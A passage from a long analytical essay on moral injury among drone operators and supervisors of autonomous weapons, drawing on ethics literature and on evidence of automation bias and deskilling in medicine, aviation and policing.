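Xue and colleagues also cite a 21.5 per cent rate of complex PTSD, a more severe form, among Ukrainian personnel who had been in combat, but this is not a figure for drone pilots. No comparable rate for Ukrainian pilots appears to exist, and the American numbers are a poor substitute because Ukrainian pilots work near the front, where Russian forces hunt them, and have reasons for fear that a crew in Nevada does not. Many of their comrades were civilians until recently, and *Psychological resilience in trench warfare* reports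 that Ukraine mobilised half a million people without combat experience early in the invasion. On the other hand, a pilot defending his own town may find it easier to justify what he does.

### Why killing on a screen can hurt

Enemark argues in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* that drone operators may be highly engaged morally, and that this puts them at risk. Many critics of drones have feared instead that operators would feel too little, comparing the work to a video game and expecting it to make killing easy. Scott Swanson fired the missile in the first intercontinental drone strike, in October 2001. Thirteen years later he still remembered a body on the screen "flailing like a ragdoll" and wrote that it had felt nothing like a game.

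Enemark thinks the lack of physical danger is part of the problem. Soldiers have traditionally felt entitled to kill partly because the enemy could kill them, and a drone operator lacks this justification. Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator, helped track five men carrying explosives through Afghanistan. His crew waited until the men were asleep, then killed them. Bryant later called this "cowardly murder" and said his trouble was moral injury more than PTSD.

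American operators also go home after each shift. A soldier abroad lives for months among other people who kill, and he can talk to them about it. An operator near Las Vegas may kill somebody in the afternoon and then have dinner with her children, in a society where killing is a crime. Enemark suspects that going back and forth between war and home makes the killing harder to justify to oneself.

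The camera that helps a drone crew tell fighters from civilians also shows them a man drinking tea or doing his laundry. Robert Graves had the same problem when his telescopic sight showed him a German having a bath. A drone crew may watch for days, fire, and then have to identify body parts. The bomber crews of the Second World War saw far less of their victims, though they were much closer to them.

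Enemark's argument is conceptual, and he says he wants to highlight the risk rather than measure it. His examples come from the few operators who have spoken publicly, and those hurt by the work may be more likely to speak. Still, his reasoning leads to predictions that researchers could check, such as that operators suffer more after killing a man they have watched for a week than after firing to save troops under attack. Enemark would consider forbidding drone strikes unless friendly ground forces needed immediate defence. Such a ban would protect operators, and some of the people under the drones, without any new technology, but it would also rule out lawful strikes on people preparing an attack.

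Autonomy would remove only some of these causes. An operator who launches an autonomous drone from Nevada may no longer have to watch the target. But she is as safe as a drone pilot there, and she still goes home to her family after work. If she reviews the recording, she may see the results as clearly as Bryant did.

### An argument from virtue on both sides

If an army could prevent moral injury by replacing soldiers with machines, it might seem obliged to do so. Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar, in *A Taste of Armageddon* (2022), consider this question from the standpoint of virtue ethics. They treat moral injury as a deterioration of character, something a just society must try to prevent. Their argument can be set out like this:

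1. Just institutions have a duty to protect the character of the people who serve them.
2. Killing in war can cause moral injury, which damages character.
3. Autonomous weapons could in principle take over the killing and so reduce the risk.
4. But soldiers who no longer make these decisions may suffer moral deskilling, which also damages character.
5. So the duty that seems to favour the machines also gives a reason against them.

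Alexander says that the three researchers find the replacement of soldiers "ethically imperative", but they do not say this in their abstract. There they ask whether armies have such an obligation and whether autonomous weapons would work better than similar solutions, then say that the proposal "evokes problematic trade-offs for the cultivation of military virtue". Citing the paper as a straightforward argument for autonomous weapons leaves out these questions and trade-offs.

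Another possible solution is the "minimally-just" missile that Galliott helped to propose, which would call off an attack on a marked hospital. This would spare the patients, and it would spare the officer who had ordered the strike by mistake from moral injury. She would still choose the targets, so she would stay in practice. For preventing this kind of injury, a weapon that can only call off attacks seems better than one that takes over the whole decision.

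The two harms are also hard to compare because a morally injured soldier usually knows that something is wrong, while a deskilled one may feel fine, and his lack of skill mostly harms civilians. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling* questions whether "deskilling" is the right concept for these weapons, and argues that the debate confuses the soldier with the warrior. If that is correct, the case against replacement is weaker, but advocates of replacement would still have to show that it reduces moral injury.

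### Would the operator feel responsible for the machine?

Alexander doubts that autonomy would reduce moral injury. He argues that an operator may become morally "enmeshed" with an autonomous weapon, so that she carries the weight of what it does even though she did not choose the target. He calls his article a "theoretical exploration", and it contains no new data on operators. Its three main parts are not equally strong.

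The most abstract argument comes from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who objected to dividing the world into people who act and things they use. When a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, Latour says that the chimp plus the stick "reach" it, in the plural, because together they form a "collective". Alexander suggests that an operator and her weapon do the same, much as Marines recite that they and their rifles will become part of each other. This may describe the action well, but it does not explain who will be troubled by it. The collective behind a strike might also include the satellite, the database and the company that wrote the software, and most of Palantir's engineers presumably do not feel about a strike as a rifleman does about his shot.

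Alexander's second piece of evidence is how soldiers treat robots. Bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots and held something like funerals for them. Some asked the workshop to repair a damaged robot's parts instead of replacing them, and on rare occasions soldiers risked their lives to protect a robot. These anecdotes show that soldiers became attached to machines that saved their lives, but grief for a robot is different from guilt about someone it killed. Soldiers also have little time to become attached to a drone that destroys itself on its first flight.

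Alexander's best argument concerns moral luck, where we judge people partly for things they could not control. In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but we would think less of him if he shrugged and drove on. Alexander imagines a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian while its owner is riding in it. She would probably feel terrible, though she was not driving. Commanders, too, can feel responsible for crimes their soldiers committed against orders. So it would be odd if an officer who launched an autonomous drone felt nothing when it killed a family.

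But "probably not nothing" is a much weaker claim than injury. The lorry driver was at the wheel, whereas an officer who activates a hundred drones may not know which one killed whom. Alexander accepts that some operators will feel detached, perhaps for years, before they look back on what they did. His argument shows that armies cannot assume autonomy will protect their people, but not that it will harm them.

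His 2024 dissertation, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Potential of Moral Injury*, lists more specific ways an operator could be harmed. The algorithm might break the law of war, or the operator might believe that letting a machine kill anyone insults human dignity. She might trust the machine against other evidence and regret it, or be unable to find out why it fired. She might also have tried to shift responsibility to the machine. Harm from opacity seems especially plausible, because a person who shot a child by mistake can at least go over what she saw, while the operator of an opaque system may never learn what went wrong or whether she could have stopped it.

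Galliott, whom Alexander quotes, has suggested another possibility, that a system may morally injure an operator by limiting her power to oversee killing in line with her own values. Some evidence from soldiers without such systems fits this. The Swedish paper quotes six accounts of morally challenging events, and at least four are about being unable to help somebody, such as a badly wounded woman whom the soldiers could not get into a helicopter. In *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel*, feeling responsible for an ally's death and being unable to respond to a threat were the strongest predictors of moral injury among stressful events on deployment.

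These soldiers suffered because they had too little power. The comparison with autonomous weapons is loose, since the Canadian finding concerns danger as well as morality. But it suggests that autonomy could change the type of injury, because fewer operators would feel that they had killed someone and more might feel that they had watched a death they couldn't prevent.

### Does good character protect the operator?

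Under Litz's definition, only someone with a conscience can suffer moral injury, since nobody can violate moral beliefs he does not have. The sociopathic soldier whom Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagined would be immune. An army that selected and trained soldiers for strong consciences might therefore cause more moral injury.

Good judgment can also prevent the act that would have caused the injury. When the acting sergeant insisted that the parcel on the motorbike was a child, she protected her crew as well, because they did not have to find out later what they had hit. But if they had overruled her and fired, she might have suffered most, because she would have known before anyone else that they were killing a child.

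Good character therefore seems to make a person commit fewer wrongs but suffer more from those she cannot prevent. Whether it protects her overall depends on how much control she has. A conscientious officer with time, a second source of information and permission to refuse can mostly avoid acts she will regret. The same officer with 43 seconds per target lacks the means to act on her conscience. No study of operators has tested this idea, but if it is right, armies that train their operators' character while letting software set the pace are putting their most conscientious people at risk of moral injury.

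Clear guidance may reduce moral injury. Olsthoorn cites 2015 research by Schut, which found that military personnel without guidelines for morally critical situations experienced more dilemmas, making moral injury more likely, though he gives no count of soldiers who were injured this way. The finding matters for new weapons because people often use them for some time before anyone writes good rules. A supervisor might not know whether to stop an autonomous drone when a crowd gathers, or whom to ask.

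A clear rule does not remove the risk of moral injury if the operator thinks the rule is wrong. According to +972 Magazine's sources, Israeli officers had guidance on how many civilians they could kill along with a junior militant. An officer who thought the number monstrous would have known what the army permitted, but she might still have felt betrayed in Shay's sense.

What soldiers believe about killing in general may matter as much as the rules. The Episcopal Church's *Military Chaplains Just War Education Project* quotes Timothy Kudo, a former Marine, who went to war believing that "Killing is always wrong, but in war, it is necessary". Anyone who holds both beliefs will violate one of them by doing his job. The Strategy Bridge's *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure* argues that ethics education could protect soldiers. A soldier who thinks all enemies are evil may kill too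 easily, and one who thinks all killing is wrong may be unable to live with a lawful killing. *Conceptualizations of War and Moral Injury* similarly warns against telling soldiers that war is pure evil, or that morality does not apply to it. This is sensible, but an army has an interest in convincing its soldiers that they did nothing wrong, so the teaching protects their character only if it also tells them when a killing would be wrong.

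### Is the distress worth keeping?

The lorry driver's remorse is not a symptom to be prevented. The philosopher David Sussman thinks other people should eventually excuse the driver, but that he should first "put up real resistance". Likewise, an operator's distress after killing a civilian can be a sign that the operator has understood what happened.

That does not make all distress valuable. Some operators blame themselves for deaths they could not have prevented, and even deserved guilt can lead to drinking, isolation or suicide. Cappuccio and colleagues' idea of deterioration seems right about the later stages of distress, but less so about the beginning. An officer may feel guilty because her character is good, and the guilt may then wear that character down until she no longer trusts or cares about anyone. An army should try to prevent this decline without getting rid of the initial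 guilt.

Whether less distress is a gain depends on how the army achieves it. If better software prevents a strike on a wedding, the guests live and the operator has nothing to regret. If the software only keeps her from seeing who died, the guests are still dead, and she has lost a reason to object to the next strike. The results on bystander deaths and long hours suggest that an army could try killing fewer bystanders and shortening the working week, without hiding anything from its crews.

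In the Dakota Digital Academy essay, Howard credits an engineering student with pointing out another possible gain from autonomy. If remote controls dull the moral sensitivity of the people who use them, an autonomous weapon avoids this effect because it has no operator. But whoever sends the weapon out may be further from its victims than any drone pilot, so the dulling might happen higher in the chain of command instead.

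Scharre also worries about this, writing that "someone should bear the moral burden of war" and asking what sort of people we would be if we gave that burden to machines. But it could fall on the general who sets the limit on civilian deaths, or the minister who starts the war, instead of a young sensor operator. They have more control over how many people die and usually see much less of the killing. Showing them the recordings might increase restraint more than sparing the operator would reduce it.

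### A study that could settle it

To find out whether autonomy lowers the rate of moral injury, researchers would need to compare crews from the same armed force who do similar missions with different systems. An army that introduces an autonomous weapon gradually could choose at random which units get it first. For the first year, some crews would approve every attack while others supervised a weapon that chose its own targets within set limits. The targets would have to include people, so supervisors of Octopus, which shoots down drones, would be the wrong group to study. The study could therefore take place only if an army had already decided to use such weapons against people, and nobody should make that decision for the sake of the research.

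Researchers should measure moral injury and PTSD separately, before the deployment and for several years afterwards, since some people do not think about what they did until they have left the service. Commanders and medical boards must not see the answers. Analysts and the officers who set the limits should take part as well, because autonomy might move the injury to them.

If 1.6 per cent of ordinary crews scored above the cut-off and autonomy halved that rate, the study would need about 2,900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Chappelle's 2014 survey, the largest in the table, had 1,084 drone operators. Comparing average scores, instead of counting people above a cut-off, would require fewer people.

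The researchers should also report the number of injured people as well as the rate, because the two could move in opposite directions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 strikes in a campaign kill bystanders, and that each gives the responsible operator a 2 per cent chance of moral injury. If there are 100 pilots and none is responsible for more than one of these strikes, one pilot will be injured on average, a rate of 1 per cent. Now suppose that 10 supervisors of autonomous weapons replace them, each responsible for five of the strikes, and that a machine's strike is only a quarter as likely to injure its supervisor. The risk for each supervisor is:

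1 − 0.995⁵ = 0.025, or 2.5 per cent

The expected number of injured people falls from 1 to 0.25, but the rate among operators rises from 1 per cent to 2.5 per cent. This result would support both Scharre's claim that fewer soldiers suffer and Alexander's worry about those who remain.

Finally, the study would need to distinguish operators who are well from those who have stopped caring, since both would score low on a questionnaire about guilt. The researchers could give everyone the same set of simulated targets at the start and end of the year and count how many of the wrong ones, such as children, each person caught. The army would have a real benefit to report if supervisors of the autonomous weapon felt better and caught as many as before. If they felt better but caught fewer, the weapon would have reduced moral injury but caused moral deskilling.

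## What medicine, aviation and policing show

No army appears to have tested whether people who supervise autonomous weapons get worse at spotting bad targets, but researchers have run similar tests on doctors and airline pilots. The results are relevant to two claims about military AI: that people lose the skills they hand over to machines, and that limits built into a machine prevent harm. There is far less data on policing, but it raises a further question about whether citizens are safer when the people who carry a state's weapons can refuse to use them.

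### Nineteen doctors in Poland

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the doctors did without it.

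The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the software, the doctors' rate fell by six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Even with the software on, they did no better than before they had it.

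Someone who saw only the last two rows would conclude that the software helps. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated its benefits because the doctors working without it had already come to depend on it. An army could make the same mistake if it compared officers' work with and without Maven after they had used it for months.

The fall may have other causes. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger and more often male. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for all the other ways patients from a waiting list might differ. They also did not know how long the doctors had spent looking. The clinics with the best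 rates at the start had the largest falls, as one would expect if those rates had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the growths the doctors missed may mostly have been the less dangerous ones.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so they don't come from rival groups. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the software, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with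 the software. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 per cent, which was no different from their first rate once the researchers had adjusted for the patients.

The trial does not rule out deskilling, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall to roughly 23 per cent to a rise to roughly 31. The Polish doctors were also switching between days with and without the software, while the Norwegians had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. If so, the Polish doctors could still recognise an adenoma but had got used to waiting for the software to mark it. An officer who moved to a job without targeting software could then expect to readjust, but one who used it every day might not have time to if the enemy jammed the connection.

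In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals neglect the skills doctors need when the software is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the software off and separate records of performance with and without it, and an army could copy both measures cheaply.

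### When the software is wrong

The experiments on bad advice are more worrying. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several, including one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced.

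Experience protected people better in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in 7 of 30 when the software had wrongly flagged an aneurysm. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 in both cases.

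Software can also mislead people by failing to flag something. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers looked at cancers that the software had missed. The median reader found 71 per cent of them when working alone and 39 per cent with the software. Staff may have made the same kind of mistake with Maven before the Minab strike.

In the one relevant trial, training did not prevent these errors. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received wrong suggestions from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received good ones. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Another experiment found that wrong advice did about as much damage when doctors thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI, so the problem may have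 more to do with how people take advice than with machines.

These experiments included far more errors than good software would make, and no patient's life depended on the answers. Large trials in real clinics have had better results. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and their reading workload was 44 per cent lower. But access to GPT-4 barely helped doctors with difficult written cases. They scored 76 per cent with it and 74 per cent without it, while the model alone scored 92 per cent.

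Sánchez suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that the difference comes from how much effort checking takes. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it again, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes about as much work as making one. Maven's yellow boxes are like the marked spot. A database entry that calls a building a military facility is more like the diagnosis, because an officer has to find other evidence before disagreeing with it.

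### Missed polyps and missed children

Medicine supports Vallor's warning about moral deskilling only by analogy, since missing a polyp is not a moral failure. The analogy works best for the part of moral skill that involves noticing things. The acting sergeant who saw a child where her crew saw a parcel did much the same thing as a good endoscopist who spots a polyp. If boxes on a screen make doctors look less carefully outside the boxes, they could have the same effect on a drone crew.

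But the sergeant also had to insist that she was right when everybody else in the room disagreed. A doctor who finds an adenoma can normally remove it without anyone objecting. An officer who weighs civilian deaths against military advantage has an even harder task, and no laboratory test will later show whether he judged correctly. Nobody could calculate his "detection rate", so it is hard to say what a decline in his skill would look like.

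The cause may also be different. Vallor attributes deskilling to a gradual loss of practice and correction, and the usual account of medical deskilling, summarised in *Ontological deskilling*, gives the same explanation. But the Polish doctors' results fell within three months after decades of practice, which looks more like a lapse of attention.

Vallor worries most about beginners, and the medical evidence on them is thin but mildly reassuring. Norway's less experienced doctors did not get worse. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of only six endoscopists, reports that trainees who had learned with the software did better later. Trainee doctors also get the correction that Vallor thinks learners need, because a laboratory examines the tissue they remove, but many targeting officers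 would have to learn without such correction.

### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for longer than doctors have. In 2016 Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann published a study of 126 pilots who flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who land only a few times a month, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

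Stephen Casner and colleagues found a different pattern in 2014, when they tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft mostly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered while the automation was flying tended to do worse. The study was small, but it is closer to Vallor's concern than the Polish one because the pilots' judgment about the situation had faded.

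Aviation has responded by keeping the autopilot and training pilots to fly without it. In 2013 the American regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. Since 2019 it has required simulator training in manual flight at low speed, manual flight with unreliable airspeed readings, and stall recovery. Pilots must do this training even if they feel confident, but the commanders Wood and Rebera describe, who judge for themselves when to delegate, have no equivalent requirement.

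Airlines also train crews to correct one another. In December 1978 a United Airlines captain circled near Portland, Oregon, dealing with a landing-gear problem until the plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. The crew had mentioned the fuel, but not forcefully enough to make him land. Crew resource management, which airlines developed after accidents like this, teaches junior members to state a concern plainly and captains to act on it. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of such training in 2001 and found that it generally changed behaviour. They could not establish that it prevented accidents, which are so rare that an effect on them is hard to measure. Researchers who study ethics training for soldiers have the same difficulty.

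### Two systems that take over from the pilot

Aviation also shows how much the design of a built-in limit matters. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona fainted in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell into a supersonic dive while his instructor shouted at him to recover. Neither character nor training could help him while he was unconscious, but software called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive. The student woke up and landed.

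The system's designers ranked its duties, with doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. It therefore waits until almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up, and a pilot can override it.

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, was also meant to keep an aircraft within safe limits. It pushed the 737 MAX's nose down if a sensor indicated it was too high. The plane had two sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, and it could keep pushing as long as the reading stayed wrong. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and assumed crews would recognise a fault and respond within about four seconds.

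In October 2018 a sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta gave false readings. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to his first officer, who could not hold the nose up. All 189 people on board died. The aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit reportedly helped the crew switch off the motor that MCAS used. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. That crew knew to switch off the motor and did so, but the plane was flying too fast for them to correct its trim by hand.

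Boeing's repair made MCAS compare both sensors, act only once for each event and never push the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back. Pilots now practise the failure in a simulator. Arkin's ethical governor shares some of the original MCAS's weaknesses, since it can apply its rules perfectly to false information. But it normally fails more safely, because if it wrongly blocks an attack, the weapon does nothing, which is usually less dangerous than forcing an airliner into a dive.

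### Police robots and the officer who refuses

In July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas. After negotiations failed, the police killed him with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot. An officer steered the robot and others made the decision, so it was no more autonomous than a piloted drone. The killing still raised a question about necessity. Police may normally kill only to protect someone from an immediate threat, and an officer operating a robot from a distance is not in immediate danger himself, though others may be.

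In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let police kill with a robot if lives were at imminent risk, no other option would do, and one of a few senior officers approved. After a week of protest, the board reversed itself and banned the practice for the time being. Police in nearby Oakland had considered a robot that could fire shotgun rounds but dropped the idea that autumn. Both debates took place in public because a 2021 California law requires elected officials to approve military equipment for the police, a requirement that armies seldom face.

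Autonomous police robots would raise a larger problem, because they would remove an obstacle that dictators face. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that dictators need soldiers and police who will obey, and that some refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers of the Volynsky regiment shot demonstrators one day and mutinied the next morning, and within a week the tsar had abdicated.

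The number of people a ruler needs matters as much as their consciences. Suppose, with invented figures, that each person has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and decides independently. Compare 100 soldiers with three people who control a fleet of robots:

chance that at least one of 100 refuses = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4 per cent

chance that at least one of 3 refuses = 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3 per cent

One refusal may achieve little. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and they went in without him. But refusals can spread. In one of Milgram's obedience experiments, most volunteers stopped after two others did.

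Arkin could object that a machine can refuse too, and that an ethical governor that forbids firing on unarmed people would be steadier than a frightened conscript. At Kent State University in 1970, American National Guardsmen fired 67 shots at student protesters in 13 seconds and killed four. A robot would not have panicked, so the objection is a good one if the government wants to spare the protesters. But a government that does not want to spare them can delete the rule, or find the two people needed for Arkin's override, more easily than it can change a soldier's conscience. The refusal argument therefore seems strongest against robots that a state could use on its own people. It is weaker for war between armies, because soldiers rarely refuse to attack an armed enemy.

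### An ethical governor for patients and carers

Arkin has also tried his governor in healthcare. Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, interviewed him about a robot for people with early Parkinson's disease. The disease can stiffen a patient's face until it shows little emotion, so the carer may misread the patient and their relationship may suffer.

The robot watches both the patient and the carer. Its "intervening governor" takes its rules from guides to occupational therapy instead of the laws of war. It steps in firmly if either of them starts shouting or walks out of the room. A second component, based on the adaptor that tracked "guilt" in the military version, estimates the carer's empathy and the patient's shame and embarrassment. This component uses subtler signals, such as gestures, to steer them before a quarrel begins.

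Arkin told Weng that the hard part was recognising when someone's dignity was at stake. In war, too, perceiving the facts was harder than writing the rules. The rules may also be harder to write for health care than for war. Arkin and colleagues thought fairly simple logic was enough for the military governor because the laws of war state clearly what they forbid, but they expected health care to need deeper reasoning.

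At the time of the interview, Arkin's group was testing the robot on people aged 50 or over, but not yet on patients. Its mistakes would do much less harm than mistakes in war. If the robot interrupts a harmless joke, the patient can tell it to be quiet and the designers can change the rule. It is therefore safer to test whether a machine can recognise humiliation in a carer's home than on a battlefield, but success there would not show that it can recognise surrender.

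### What changes when there is an enemy

Wood and Rebera see significant overlap between medicine and war in the use of opaque systems, and several lessons carry over. People tend to follow advice that they cannot easily check. Practice without the machine seems worth the time. The repairs to MCAS also suggest that designers of a targeting system should have it compare independent sources, limit what it can do based on a single reading, and tell operators how it fails.

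An adversary makes all of this less reliable. An adenoma or a mountain in an F-16's path does not try to deceive the software, but an enemy who learns what the software looks for will change his appearance. An error rate from last year's tests may therefore be wrong by the second week of a war. Enemies deceive people too, but they may have to deceive each crew separately, while one trick could work on every copy of a program.

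Targeting officers also get much less feedback than endoscopists or airlines, which can learn from the flight recorders that investigators recover after crashes. Officers would gain little from practising with the software off unless someone told them afterwards which targets they had got wrong, so armies would need simulators or old cases in which the truth is known.

Military secrecy keeps the remaining evidence of failures from people who could use it. Within three days of the Ethiopian crash, regulators in most of the world had grounded the 737 MAX, and anyone can now read the investigators' reports. In medicine, by contrast, Sánchez reports that hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program that predicts sepsis before anyone had evaluated it independently. The program missed two thirds of cases, and doctors could not notice this because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. Armies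 have a stronger reason for secrecy than software companies, because an enemy would exploit a published list of weaknesses. However, inspectors with security clearance could still look for failures.

The greatest difference between war and medicine or aviation is that war permits killing. A doctor and her patient want the same thing, and every death on an airliner is a failure. In war, some deaths are lawful, so the number of deaths does not measure how well anyone judged. Tests like those on doctors and pilots could show whether officers still notice a school on a target list, but not whether they still hesitate, as Robert Graves did, before a killing that the law allows.
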